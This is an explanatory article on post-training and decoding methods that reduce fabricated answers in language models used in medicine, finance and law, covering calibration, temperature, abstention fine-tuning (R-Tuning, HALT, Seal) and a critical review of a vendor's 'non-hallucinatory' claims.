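# Post-training methods to reduce fabricated answers in language models used in regulated industries

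## Fabricated answers, token probabilities and abstention

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large collection of writing. It produces fluent answers whether or not it has the information they require. Researchers call plausible but false output a hallucination. In medicine, finance and law, the most harmful kind is often the fabricated answer, a specific answer presented as known that neither the supplied documents nor the facts support. Developers try to reduce fabricated answers through post-training, which is any training after the model's initial training on that collection, and by changing how they run the finished model.

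Suppose an analyst gives a model a company's annual report and asks what bonus the chief executive received. The report gives the executive's salary but no bonus. If the model replies "$1.2 million", it has fabricated an answer. The right reply is an abstention, such as "Unknown". If the analyst asks for the salary instead, the model could give the correct figure, give a wrong one, or abstain even though the figure is in the report.

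Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The older model was slightly more accurate but made nearly three times as many errors.

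Coverage, the share of all questions that a model answers, was 48% for the first model and 99% for the second. Of the questions they answered, the first got about 46% right and the second about 24%. But a model that always abstained would be useless even though it never fabricated an answer, and the first model may have abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly.

A fabrication rate is the share of unanswerable questions that a model answers, so it can't be measured with SimpleQA, whose questions all have answers. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which researchers asked 57 models about 200 invented species names and told them that "NA" was an acceptable reply. Of the 11,399 replies, 33.6% assigned a property to an invented species. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%, so a single rate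 for language models in general is a poor guide to any one of them.

### Answers from documents and answers from memory

The species test relied on what the model remembered from training. That memory is held in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and nobody can simply look up what they contain. The bonus question is easier to judge because it relies on a document, and anyone can read the report and see that the figure is missing.

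The two sources also mix. A model may reproduce the executive's true bonus from a news story in its training data. The report does not support that figure, so a test restricted to the report would count it as an answer to an unanswerable question, even though the model did not invent it. *MemoReason* (2026), a study of how memory affects reasoning over supplied text, found a small but steady effect of this sort. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 69.7% on factual questions and 66.5% on fully fictitious ones, and a gap of about three points remained at each temperature setting tested.

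Fabricated answers from memory tend to differ from one run to the next, because the model produces them without sufficient knowledge. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls such answers confabulations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (reading its replies as day and month, the format they had asked for), but his birthday is in autumn.

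### From logits to a reply

A model does not handle text letter by letter. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words: Kalai and colleagues note that a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In the form that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, it includes the sampling temperature T:

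p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The model samples each output token from this distribution, according to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division. At T = 1 the distribution is the one the model learned, and as T approaches zero nearly all the probability moves to the top token, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it divides by zero, so by convention that setting means greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the token with the highest logit.

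This version of the missing bonus example assumes that each possible reply is a single token. One false figure has a logit of 2.0, "Unknown" has 1.5, and a second false figure has 0. At T = 1, the exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.00, which add up to 12.87. Dividing each by the total gives the probabilities in the first row of the table.

| Temperature | First false figure | "Unknown" | Second false figure | Any false figure |
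|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 12% | under 0.1% | 88% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes this model worse because it removes the randomness that produced its only abstentions. If the first two logits are swapped, "Unknown" ranks highest, so lowering the temperature helps, and at T = 0 the model abstains every time. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number changes the distances between them but never their order. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) makes the general point that temperature affects how a system explores the distribution but doesn't change the model's knowledge.

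Real replies contain several tokens, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Ten tokens at 90% each, for example, make a reply with a probability of only 35%. Because long products get very small, practitioners usually add log-probabilities instead. In the first row of the table, the natural logarithms are about −0.56, −1.06 and −2.56.

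Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable reply. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to "Unknown" and 5% to each of twelve dollar figures. "Unknown" is by far the most probable single reply. But if all twelve figures begin with a dollar sign, the dollar sign has a 60% probability at the first step, so greedy decoding picks it and the model gives a figure instead of abstaining.

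### Training stages and confidence

Training changes the logits that temperature later rescales, and it happens in stages. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that in pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large corpus and absorbs the errors and outdated information in that corpus along with the knowledge. The result is a base model. Post-training then usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts paired with the desired replies. It often also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model's replies are scored and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

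Either method can raise the logit of "Unknown", but it is harder to raise it only when the model's answer would probably be wrong. That requires an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, use the familiar comparison with a weather forecaster, whose "30% chance of rain" should be followed by rain about 30% of the time. If the model is calibrated, an operator can set a confidence threshold, the probability of being correct below which the model should abstain.

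Calibration alone is a weak virtue, however. Take a model that is right on 30% of questions and attaches 30% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is no help at all in telling the good answers from the bad. A common measure that also rewards telling them apart is the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (q_i − y_i)²

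In this formula q_i is the confidence in answer i, y_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and N is the number of answers. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer has a squared error of 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%. The model that gives every answer 30% confidence scores 0.21, while one that gave full confidence to its correct answers and none to the rest would score zero. Reporting the true probability of being correct also gives the best expected score. If that probability is p, the expected squared error from reporting q is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

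### Why pretraining produces false statements

Errors in the training text can cause a model to produce falsehoods, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model should produce them even if every sentence in that text is true.

Their proof compares writing with sorting. Divide all the plausible statements of some kind into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. Now build a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors drawn at random, and the task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the sorter, because it assigns a probability to every statement: label a statement valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. Write err for the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv for the share of test items it mislabels (the letters stand for "is it valid").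 Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, loosely measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

Both ways of mislabeling an item correspond to errors in the model's generated text. The first is to label an error as valid, which happens only if the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. Because the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the rate of generated errors as to the misclassification rate. The second is to label a valid statement as invalid because its probability fell below the threshold. If δ is small, the model puts about as much probability below the threshold as the training text does. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability in total,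 and the rest goes to errors.

So the bound is strongest when there are few valid statements, many errors and a small δ. Pretraining keeps δ small because it optimizes the model's predictions. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling that probability down or up would improve those predictions.

True and false statements are hard for a model to tell apart when the facts follow no pattern. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell good spelling from bad even in words it has rarely met, but birthdays do not. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) explains the distinction between arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, and systematic facts, such as which of two decimals is larger, where a rule settles cases that nobody has written down.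 An executive's bonus is an arbitrary fact, while the sum of salary and bonus is systematic once both numbers are available.

For arbitrary facts, the bound could in principle be computed from the training data. It uses the singleton rate, the share of training examples that give a fact whose question appears exactly once in the data. This draws on Alan Turing's idea of using items seen once to estimate the probability of meeting unseen ones. If 20% of the items in a sample have turned up only once, the chance that the next item will be new is also roughly 20%. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the pretraining text, a base model should err on at least 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals, by contrast, appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

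The full theorem subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate, so the 20% is rounded:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a single question (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, which leaves just under 19% before any allowance for miscalibration. The guarantee is meant for training on a very large scale; with only a million examples, the third term alone subtracts nearly 12 points.

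Adding many "I don't know" answers to the training text would not resolve most hallucinations, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*. The theorem counts abstentions as valid and applies to text containing any number of them. A base model imitates its training text, so it gives a date where the text would give one, even for people whose dates it has never seen.

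*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier derived the link between fabrication and facts seen once, for a simpler setting without prompts or abstentions. Miao and Kearns tested that version on very simple models, which predict each item in a record only from the item before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) and varied how often each record was repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the increase one would expect from the share of facts seen once alone, but the theorem allows for this because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

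The bound is only a minimum, and some fabrications have other causes. Book and article references tend to appear in many places, such as personal pages, CVs and other papers, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a plain database.

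### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate, they describe a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because its output looks nothing like ordinary text. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires a model that makes no errors to have a large δ. Post-training can move a model away from imitating text. They attribute the persistence of fabrication after post-training largely to tests whose grading rewards guessing over abstaining.

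Calibration leads to fabricated answers in the theorem, but it can help prevent them if the model uses its probabilities to decide whether to answer. Suppose a model gives each of the 365 possible dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if the model answers by sampling from them, it will name a false date 364 times out of 365 on average. If it instead answers only when a date's probability exceeds a confidence threshold, it will abstain.

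Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Working in the 2023 setting, they measure how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. A model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone does not remove the problem. This is compatible with the database program, which never makes a statement it has not stored, but it shows how narrow that program is. The result also depends on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but much less so for conclusions that follow from a document.

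*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) raises a more serious difficulty. It assumes perfect data, optimal training, permission to abstain, and a closed world in which any statement outside a finite list of known facts counts as false. Only the model's memory is limited. Guo and Li prove that if true statements are rare among plausible ones, the most efficient use of that memory is to give high confidence to all the facts and also to some falsehoods. In the simplest case, a memory that accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of false statements needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. That is about 6.6 bits at 1% and 10 bits at 0.1%, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. With memory fixed, the model can accept fewer falsehoods only by rejecting more facts, which makes it abstain needlessly. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small models trained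 on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs).

This changes the practical question from whether a model can stop fabricating to how many good answers it must give up to do so, though it does not refute the database program, which has all the memory it needs. The number should depend on where the facts are. Guo and Li point out that external sources remove the memory limit, and the analyst's question about the bonus comes with its source attached. A model can reply "Unknown" there without any stored knowledge of executive pay, but it must recognise that the figure is not in the report, and supplying the report does not guarantee that it will. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that when a model's search finds nothing, the usual grading still rewards a guess.

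## Training on examples that teach the model to say it does not know

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives the model an answer to imitate for every question, including those it has no information about, so it learns to answer even when it doesn't know. The most direct remedy is to find the questions the model gets wrong, make "I don't know" the target reply to them, and fine-tune as usual.

Training a model to say "I don't know" can prevent many more wrong answers than correct ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 on short factual questions, half of which it could not answer beforehand. When they trained it on the true answer to every question, the model answered all the test questions and got 43.0% of them right. When they replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't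 know", it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As shares of all the test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% and wrong ones from 57% to about 22%, or about five fewer wrong answers for each correct answer lost.

The training takes little computation. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in five to six hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, and a 70-billion-parameter model in three to four hours on eight of them. The finished model needs no extra computation when it answers. The training set is also easy to audit, because it is a list of questions and desired replies. Reviewers at a bank or hospital can read it and check the wrong answers that led to each "I don't know", although they would still have to test the model to find out what it learned.

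### Labelling questions as known or unknown

The developer starts with questions that have trusted answers. The model answers each question several times, since a single answer can be right or wrong by chance. Gekhman and colleagues used ten prompts per question, each opening with a different set of four worked examples. For each prompt, they took one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. This produced 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the whole dataset, so labelling can be a large part of the cost.

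The next step is to compare the answers with the truth. Gekhman and colleagues sorted their questions into four categories:

| Category | The model's answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never right, sampled answer sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
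| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

The developer must decide which of these questions should get "I don't know" as the answer. A rule that relabels a question only if the model fails every time would relabel 36% of them. A rule that relabels a question if the model's single greedy answer is wrong would relabel more than half, because it would also catch all the weakly known questions and some of the maybe known ones. The model has some chance of answering many of these extra questions correctly.

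The developer then writes the target replies and fine-tunes the model on them. For a known question, the target is the true answer. For an unknown question, it can be just a statement that the model does not know, or the true answer followed by an expression of doubt.

All these labels describe what a particular model remembers. When a question is about a supplied document that lacks the answer, as in the example of the chief executive's bonus, a developer can write "Unknown" as the target without sampling the model's answers.

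### R-Tuning and the trouble with new facts

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version of this method in *R-Tuning*. They had the model answer each training question once, then added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model had got it right and "I am unsure" if it had not. On three sets of questions that contradict common sense or contain made-up concepts, LLaMA-7B declined to answer 95% to 99% after R-Tuning, compared with 18% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning.

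A model that declined every question would score 100% on those sets, so Zhang and colleagues also measured average precision on ordinary questions. This score is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in ten of twelve comparisons, though often by a point or less. The largest gap was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning.

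They also tried labelling without checking any answers. The model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and they computed the entropy of its answers:

u = −Σ_j p_j ln p_j

Here p_j is the share of the ten responses that gave answer j. The entropy is zero if all ten agree and rises as the answers vary more. The half of the questions with the highest entropy were labeled "I am unsure". This version beat the original in eight of the twelve comparisons. It would detect uncertainty on questions like the birthday one, where DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, but it treats a model as certain if it gives the same wrong date all ten times.

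In both versions, the target for an unknown question still contained the true answer, so the model was also learning facts it had not known. Gekhman and colleagues showed that this can do harm. They varied the share of unknown questions in the training data, always with true answers as targets, and found that the model learned the unknown examples much more slowly. If training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned all of them and did worse on the held-out questions. Between those two points, the accuracy of a model trained only on unknown examples fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. It also got many questions wrong that it had been able to answer, as its accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

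A straight line fits the relationship well:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (N_known / N) − 8.3 · (N_unknown / N)

N is the number of training examples, and N_known and N_unknown are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned. Accuracy is in percent. Learning an unknown fact lowers accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raises it. With "I don't know" as the target, this loss largely disappeared. Accuracy on the answered questions was 61.8% at both points, and the share of questions answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%. These results cover only one model and short questions, because the labelling was too expensive to repeat on others.

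Later work suggests why the choice of target matters so much. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a 2024 finding by Kang and colleagues that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the replies it saw on unfamiliar training examples. If those replies gave specific names and dates, the model produces a specific name or date, but it should abstain if they were abstentions.

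Some developers dropped questions the model could not answer from the training data, and others used the model's own answers as targets so that training added no new facts. But dropping too many questions can lower accuracy, because the model also needs training on facts it recalls unreliably. Gekhman and colleagues got 40.5% accuracy from training only on "highly known" questions, which the model answers reliably, and 43.6% from training on "maybe known" ones, which it answers correctly only some of the time.

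### HALT: abstaining from part of an answer

When a question needs a long answer, a model that says "I don't know" also withholds the parts it would get right, such as nine correct facts about a person when only a tenth is wrong. HALT, a method from Franzmeyer and colleagues, labels the pieces of an answer separately.

The developer first shows the pretrained model four worked examples and samples five responses to each training question. The developer then splits each response into fragments. A fragment is a single statement in a biography, a sentence in a medical answer, a step in a mathematical solution or a line in a program. A larger model, Llama3-405B, checks the fragments against a trusted text, such as the full Wikipedia article on the biography's subject or a reference solution.

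HALT treats errors differently depending on the kind of answer. It deletes false facts from a biography and keeps the rest, because the facts don't depend on each other. In a solution, where each step builds on earlier ones, it removes everything from the first error onwards and writes "Unsure from here". For example, one training question is what fraction of a rectangle a triangle with the same base and height takes up. A cautious target answer gives the triangle's area followed by "Unsure from here", while a less cautious one continues to the rectangle's area or the final answer.

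The developer sets how cautious the model is by choosing which of the five sampled responses to use. A less accurate response leaves a shorter target once the errors are removed, and a model trained on shorter targets stops sooner. Franzmeyer and colleagues used the best, second-best or third-best response. The two worst could produce models that gave almost no correct content.

The fine-tuning uses the ordinary loss. The targets add no new facts because they are correct text that the model itself produced, but they include the checker's mistakes. The researchers labelled 300 responses per task by hand to measure these mistakes and found that the checker, Llama3-405B, mislabelled about 3% of biographical statements, 8% of medical sentences and 15% of lines of code.

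The experiments covered Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Gemma2-9B and Mistral-7B on biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and introductory programming. Correctness is the share of fragments in the model's answer that are right. Completeness is the number of correct fragments divided by the number a full answer needs. A single Llama3-70B model, trained on all four tasks at the most cautious setting, reached 87% correctness, against 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its completeness was only 25%, or 53% of what ordinary fine-tuning achieved.

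By these averages, out of every 100 fragments that full answers would need, ordinary fine-tuning supplies roughly 47 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, while HALT supplies about 25 correct and 4 wrong. Many users in medicine or law would accept that trade-off, though it loses nearly half of the correct material.

To see whether HALT does more than make this exchange, one can look at the F1 score, the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness. The comparisons include a method from Cheng and colleagues (2024) that trains a model either to answer in full or to abstain completely, and a control that cuts fragments from the end of answers at random until they are as short as HALT's. These are the scores for Llama3-70B trained on each task separately:

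| Training | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Random trimming | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Full answer or full abstention | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

Partial abstention beats full abstention on every task. The gap is largest in programming, where a single bad line is enough to make an all-or-nothing model refuse. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, HALT is clearly ahead only on biographies. On the other tasks, it mostly loses as much completeness as it gains in correctness. HALT compares better when completeness counts only what the pretrained model could already get right, scoring 0.68 against 0.35 on biographies and 0.83 against 0.71 on programming.

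HALT's training targets for biographies contain "Unsure from here" only if every statement was false, so a reader of a shortened biography gets no sign that anything is missing. A variant of HALT keeps the doubtful fragments and marks them "Uncertain". In mathematics, medicine and programming, this variant retained about as much content as ordinary fine-tuning, and the unmarked parts were about as reliable as HALT's usual output. The variant seems better for an analyst who can look up the marked parts.

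### Seal: abstention in the training objective

HALT sets its labels before fine-tuning begins. *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Seal, which instead calculates how much to abstain at each token during training. Seal adds a reject token, meaning "I can't predict this", to the model's vocabulary.

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the negative log-probability of each true token, which pushes that probability towards one whether or not the model had any basis for the fact. Seal divides the target between the true token and the reject token:

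L = −Σ_t [(1 − α_t) log p_t(true) + α_t log p_t(reject)]

α_t = τ · (1 − p_t(true) / p_t(top))

Here p_t(top) is the probability of the token the model ranks highest at position t, and τ caps the share that can go to rejection. Huang and colleagues set τ to 0.5. If the true token already ranks highest, the ratio is one, α is zero and training proceeds as usual. If the model gives 60% to a wrong surname and 6% to the right one, the ratio is 0.1 and α is 0.45, so the training target is 55% on the right surname and 45% on rejection. The model still learns the new fact, but less strongly. A second loss term, −log(1 − p_t(reject)), discourages needless rejection wherever the model already ranks the right token highest.

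Huang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to write 10,000 short questions and 2,000 long ones from Wikipedia. They selected the questions so that about 60% were known and 40% unknown. A short question counted as known if Llama-3-8B answered it correctly, and a long one if its Wikipedia page drew over 10,000 views a month. They trained Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B on this data.

In the main tests the model never outputs the reject token, so it answers everything. Seal instead uses the token's probability to choose between candidate answers. It runs a beam search, which keeps several partial replies going at once (eight for short questions), and lowers the score of those where rejection was likely. The results for Llama-3-8B therefore measure accuracy at full coverage:

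| Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, % correct | 67.03 | 64.09 | 66.52 |
| Natural Questions, % correct | 37.31 | 35.68 | 39.50 |
| PopQA, % correct | 33.17 | 32.30 | 38.95 |
| SimpleQA, % correct | 9.22 | 8.71 | 9.48 |
| Biographies, factual score | 33.05 | 24.95 | 29.75 |
| Biographies, correct claims each | 29.26 | 13.87 | 17.68 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse in every row of the table, which extends the finding of Gekhman and colleagues to long answers. Seal recovered the loss on short questions but only part of it on biographies. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, however, Seal still scored below the original model on all four short tests. Seal therefore mainly limits the harm that fine-tuning does.

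Some of Seal's gain also comes from its beam search. On the four short tests, Llama-3-8B averages 35.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 38.6% with Seal. With greedy decoding, which all the baselines used, Seal averages 37.1%, compared with 37.2% for training only on known questions. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) tested Seal on newer models with its penalty but without beam search. Their factual average combines a hallucination detector with two question sets that come with retrieved documents. Seal scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B (75.0 against 73.0), lower on Qwen3-4B (73.0 against 74.0) and the same on Llama 3.1 8B.

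Seal also has an abstention mode, in which the system replaces the reply with a refusal if the model outputs the reject token. Huang and colleagues report that this beat R-Tuning both at answering known questions and at declining unknown ones. A higher τ led to more refusals of unknown questions but somewhat worse results on known ones. The reject token's probability is an informative but imprecise sign of whether the model knows the answer. On known questions, it was below 10% in 75.2% of cases. On unknown questions, the token ranked among the top three in 77.8% of cases, but not all of these would lead to a refusal, because greedy decoding outputs only the top-ranked token.

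### Stale and noisy labels

Any method that labels questions in advance bases the labels on the model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes the model. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that this mismatch is one of two reasons trained models refuse to answer too often. They report that standard abstention training reduced accuracy by more than a third on both TriviaQA (from 45.05% to 28.57%) and Natural Questions (from 24.65% to 15.93%).

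To show how "I don't know" labels become outdated during training, they fine-tuned a trial copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the questions it knew best, then retested it. The probability it assigned to the correct option rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where that probability had started below 50%. A developer who had labeled those questions "I don't know" at the start would be training the model to refuse questions it was getting better at answering.

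The other reason is that similar questions can get opposite labels. For example, a model correctly answers "Chicago" when asked which city has O'Hare International Airport, but gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is in Rockford. The training data then pairs the O'Hare question with "Chicago" and the Rockford question with "I don't know", although the model represents the two questions almost identically. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the trained model refuses to answer the O'Hare question too.

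Their remedy uses the trial copy to filter the training data. They drop an unknown question if the trial copy got better at it, and from the rest they keep only those on which the model's answers were least certain. They report fewer needless abstentions and better overall performance. But because the filter selects questions on which the model is uncertain, it tends to leave out those where the model is confidently wrong, which are the errors a user is least likely to catch.

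An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, blame noise in the labels, such as lucky guesses and correct answers that fail on formatting. They train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether it will answer correctly, then fine-tune the model on only the 25% of questions where the classifier's prediction is clearest. They score models by averaging how well they answer known questions and how well they abstain on unknown ones. On TriviaQA, their method scored 77.1 for Llama3-8B and 77.6 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 74.4 and 75.0 for R-Tuning. Both components of the score improved for each model, so the gain wasn't just a shift towards answering or abstaining.

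Careful labelling may prevent much of the staleness. Gekhman and colleagues counted a question as unknown only after 170 failures, and no fine-tuned model later answered more than 3.2% of such test questions correctly, compared with up to 17.2% of weakly known questions. A label based on a single wrong answer mixes the two groups, and labels for weakly known questions are more likely to go out of date. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) instead computes a graded knowledge score from several sampled answers and uses it to scale how strongly each example affects training.

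Seal needs no stored labels because it recomputes α from the current model at each step. *KARL* (2026) similarly re-estimates which questions the model can answer during reinforcement learning. With the other methods, a company that replaces its base model should redo the labelling, since the old labels were based on the previous model.

### Whether the model learns only a habit of refusing

A model could also learn a surface pattern, such as refusing questions that resemble the refused examples, regardless of what it knows. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, tested techniques that make a model abstain on chosen concepts. Abstention rates were above 80% on those concepts but dropped by 19% on narrower concepts within them, as poodles are within dogs. This suggests that abstention can be limited to cases close to the examples.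 However, the researchers chose the concepts themselves, so the test does not show whether a model can learn to recognise gaps in its own knowledge.

R-Tuning provides some evidence that training can teach a model to recognize which questions it cannot answer. Zhang and colleagues compared their entropy-based version with an ordinarily fine-tuned model that answered each question ten times and used the agreement among its answers as its confidence. R-Tuning had higher average precision in all twelve comparisons, which it could not have achieved by refusing indiscriminately. They conclude that refusal is a skill that carries over to new tasks, but this claim needs tests on unfamiliar questions.

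The HALT paper also compares its method with random trimming, which shortens answers without regard to what the model knows. On biographies, HALT clearly outperformed random trimming with all four models. On medical questions, the two methods' F1 scores were within 0.02 of each other for every model, so these scores give little evidence that HALT had learned the limits of the model's medical knowledge.

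## Training that pushes token probabilities towards zero or one

*Overcoming LLM hallucinations in regulated industries* (Burchard and Halperin, March 2026), a post on AWS's machine-learning blog, reports a hallucination rate of 0.03% for a fine-tuned version of Nova Lite, one of Amazon's language models. Burchard and Halperin wrote the post for Artificial Genius, a company that Paul Burchard founded. Their training examples resemble those in the previous section, but they explain the result differently. They think a model fabricates because it generates answers by probability, so they train it until its token probabilities are close to zero or one.

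### The claim

Burchard and Halperin describe their model as probabilistic on input but deterministic on output. The model uses everything it has learned about language to understand a document and a question, whatever their wording, but it should not guess at an answer. They therefore limit it to what they call non-generative questions, which it can answer by extracting information from the document or verifying a statement against it.

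Their examples use a short statement that revenue grew by 15% year over year. If a user asks for the annual revenue growth, the model should reply "15%". If the user asks for a quotation that shows this, it should copy the sentence. If the user asks about the chief executive's bonus, which the statement does not mention, it should reply "Unknown". A long reply can still be non-generative if the model copies it from the document.

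Burchard and Halperin argue that setting the temperature to zero often fails to prevent hallucinations. They instead fine-tune the model to push its next-token log-probabilities "toward absolute ones or zeros". They presumably mean probabilities, because a log-probability cannot be greater than zero. They are right at least that changing the temperature cannot make "Unknown" more likely than a false figure with a higher logit.

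They also mention a deterministic layer that verifies the output, but the system they describe has no separate checking program. It consists of stored training data, a training job and the fine-tuned model, which customers reach through AWS's hosting service. Any determinism would have to come from the fine-tuning or the decoding settings.

The claim matters because Burchard and Halperin say the model is reliable enough to run long automated workflows in which only one step needs a human check. At that step, another model, Nova Premier, turns a free-form request into structured instructions. The company sells the workflow software, without the models, for $5 per user per hour. The vendor describes the product as "Non-Hallucinatory" in its AWS Marketplace listing, *Artificial Genius Orthix version 2*. The listing has no customer reviews, and AWS does not warrant that vendors' descriptions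 are accurate.

Burchard and Halperin call the method patented but give no patent number. Trea's *Paul Burchard*, a list of Burchard's patents as of January 2026, includes no granted patent whose title clearly matches the method. Most of the grants belong to Goldman Sachs, where Burchard used to work, and cover subjects such as blockchains and quantum computing. The closest match is a January 2025 application called "Artificial Intelligence for Solving Domain-Specific Problems", but the title is too general to show whether it covers the method.

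### The training recipe

Each training example contains a document, a question and the desired reply. A system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text, tells the model to answer "Unknown" if the document does not contain the answer. The company's own software generates both answerable and unanswerable examples, varying the documents, questions and answers as widely as it can.

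Others had tried similar training. Li, Tang and Yang (2024), in *Know the Unknown*, studied how to train models to reply "I do not know" when the supplied context lacks the answer, and attributed models' tendency not to do so mainly to existing instruction datasets. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, built a training set of 31,487 responses to 11,151 questions around terms that do not exist. Burchard and Halperin acknowledge that many people have tried the "Unknown" instruction. They attribute their own success to asking only non-generative questions. They say it is mathematically impossible for the instruction to work for other questions, but they give no theorem.

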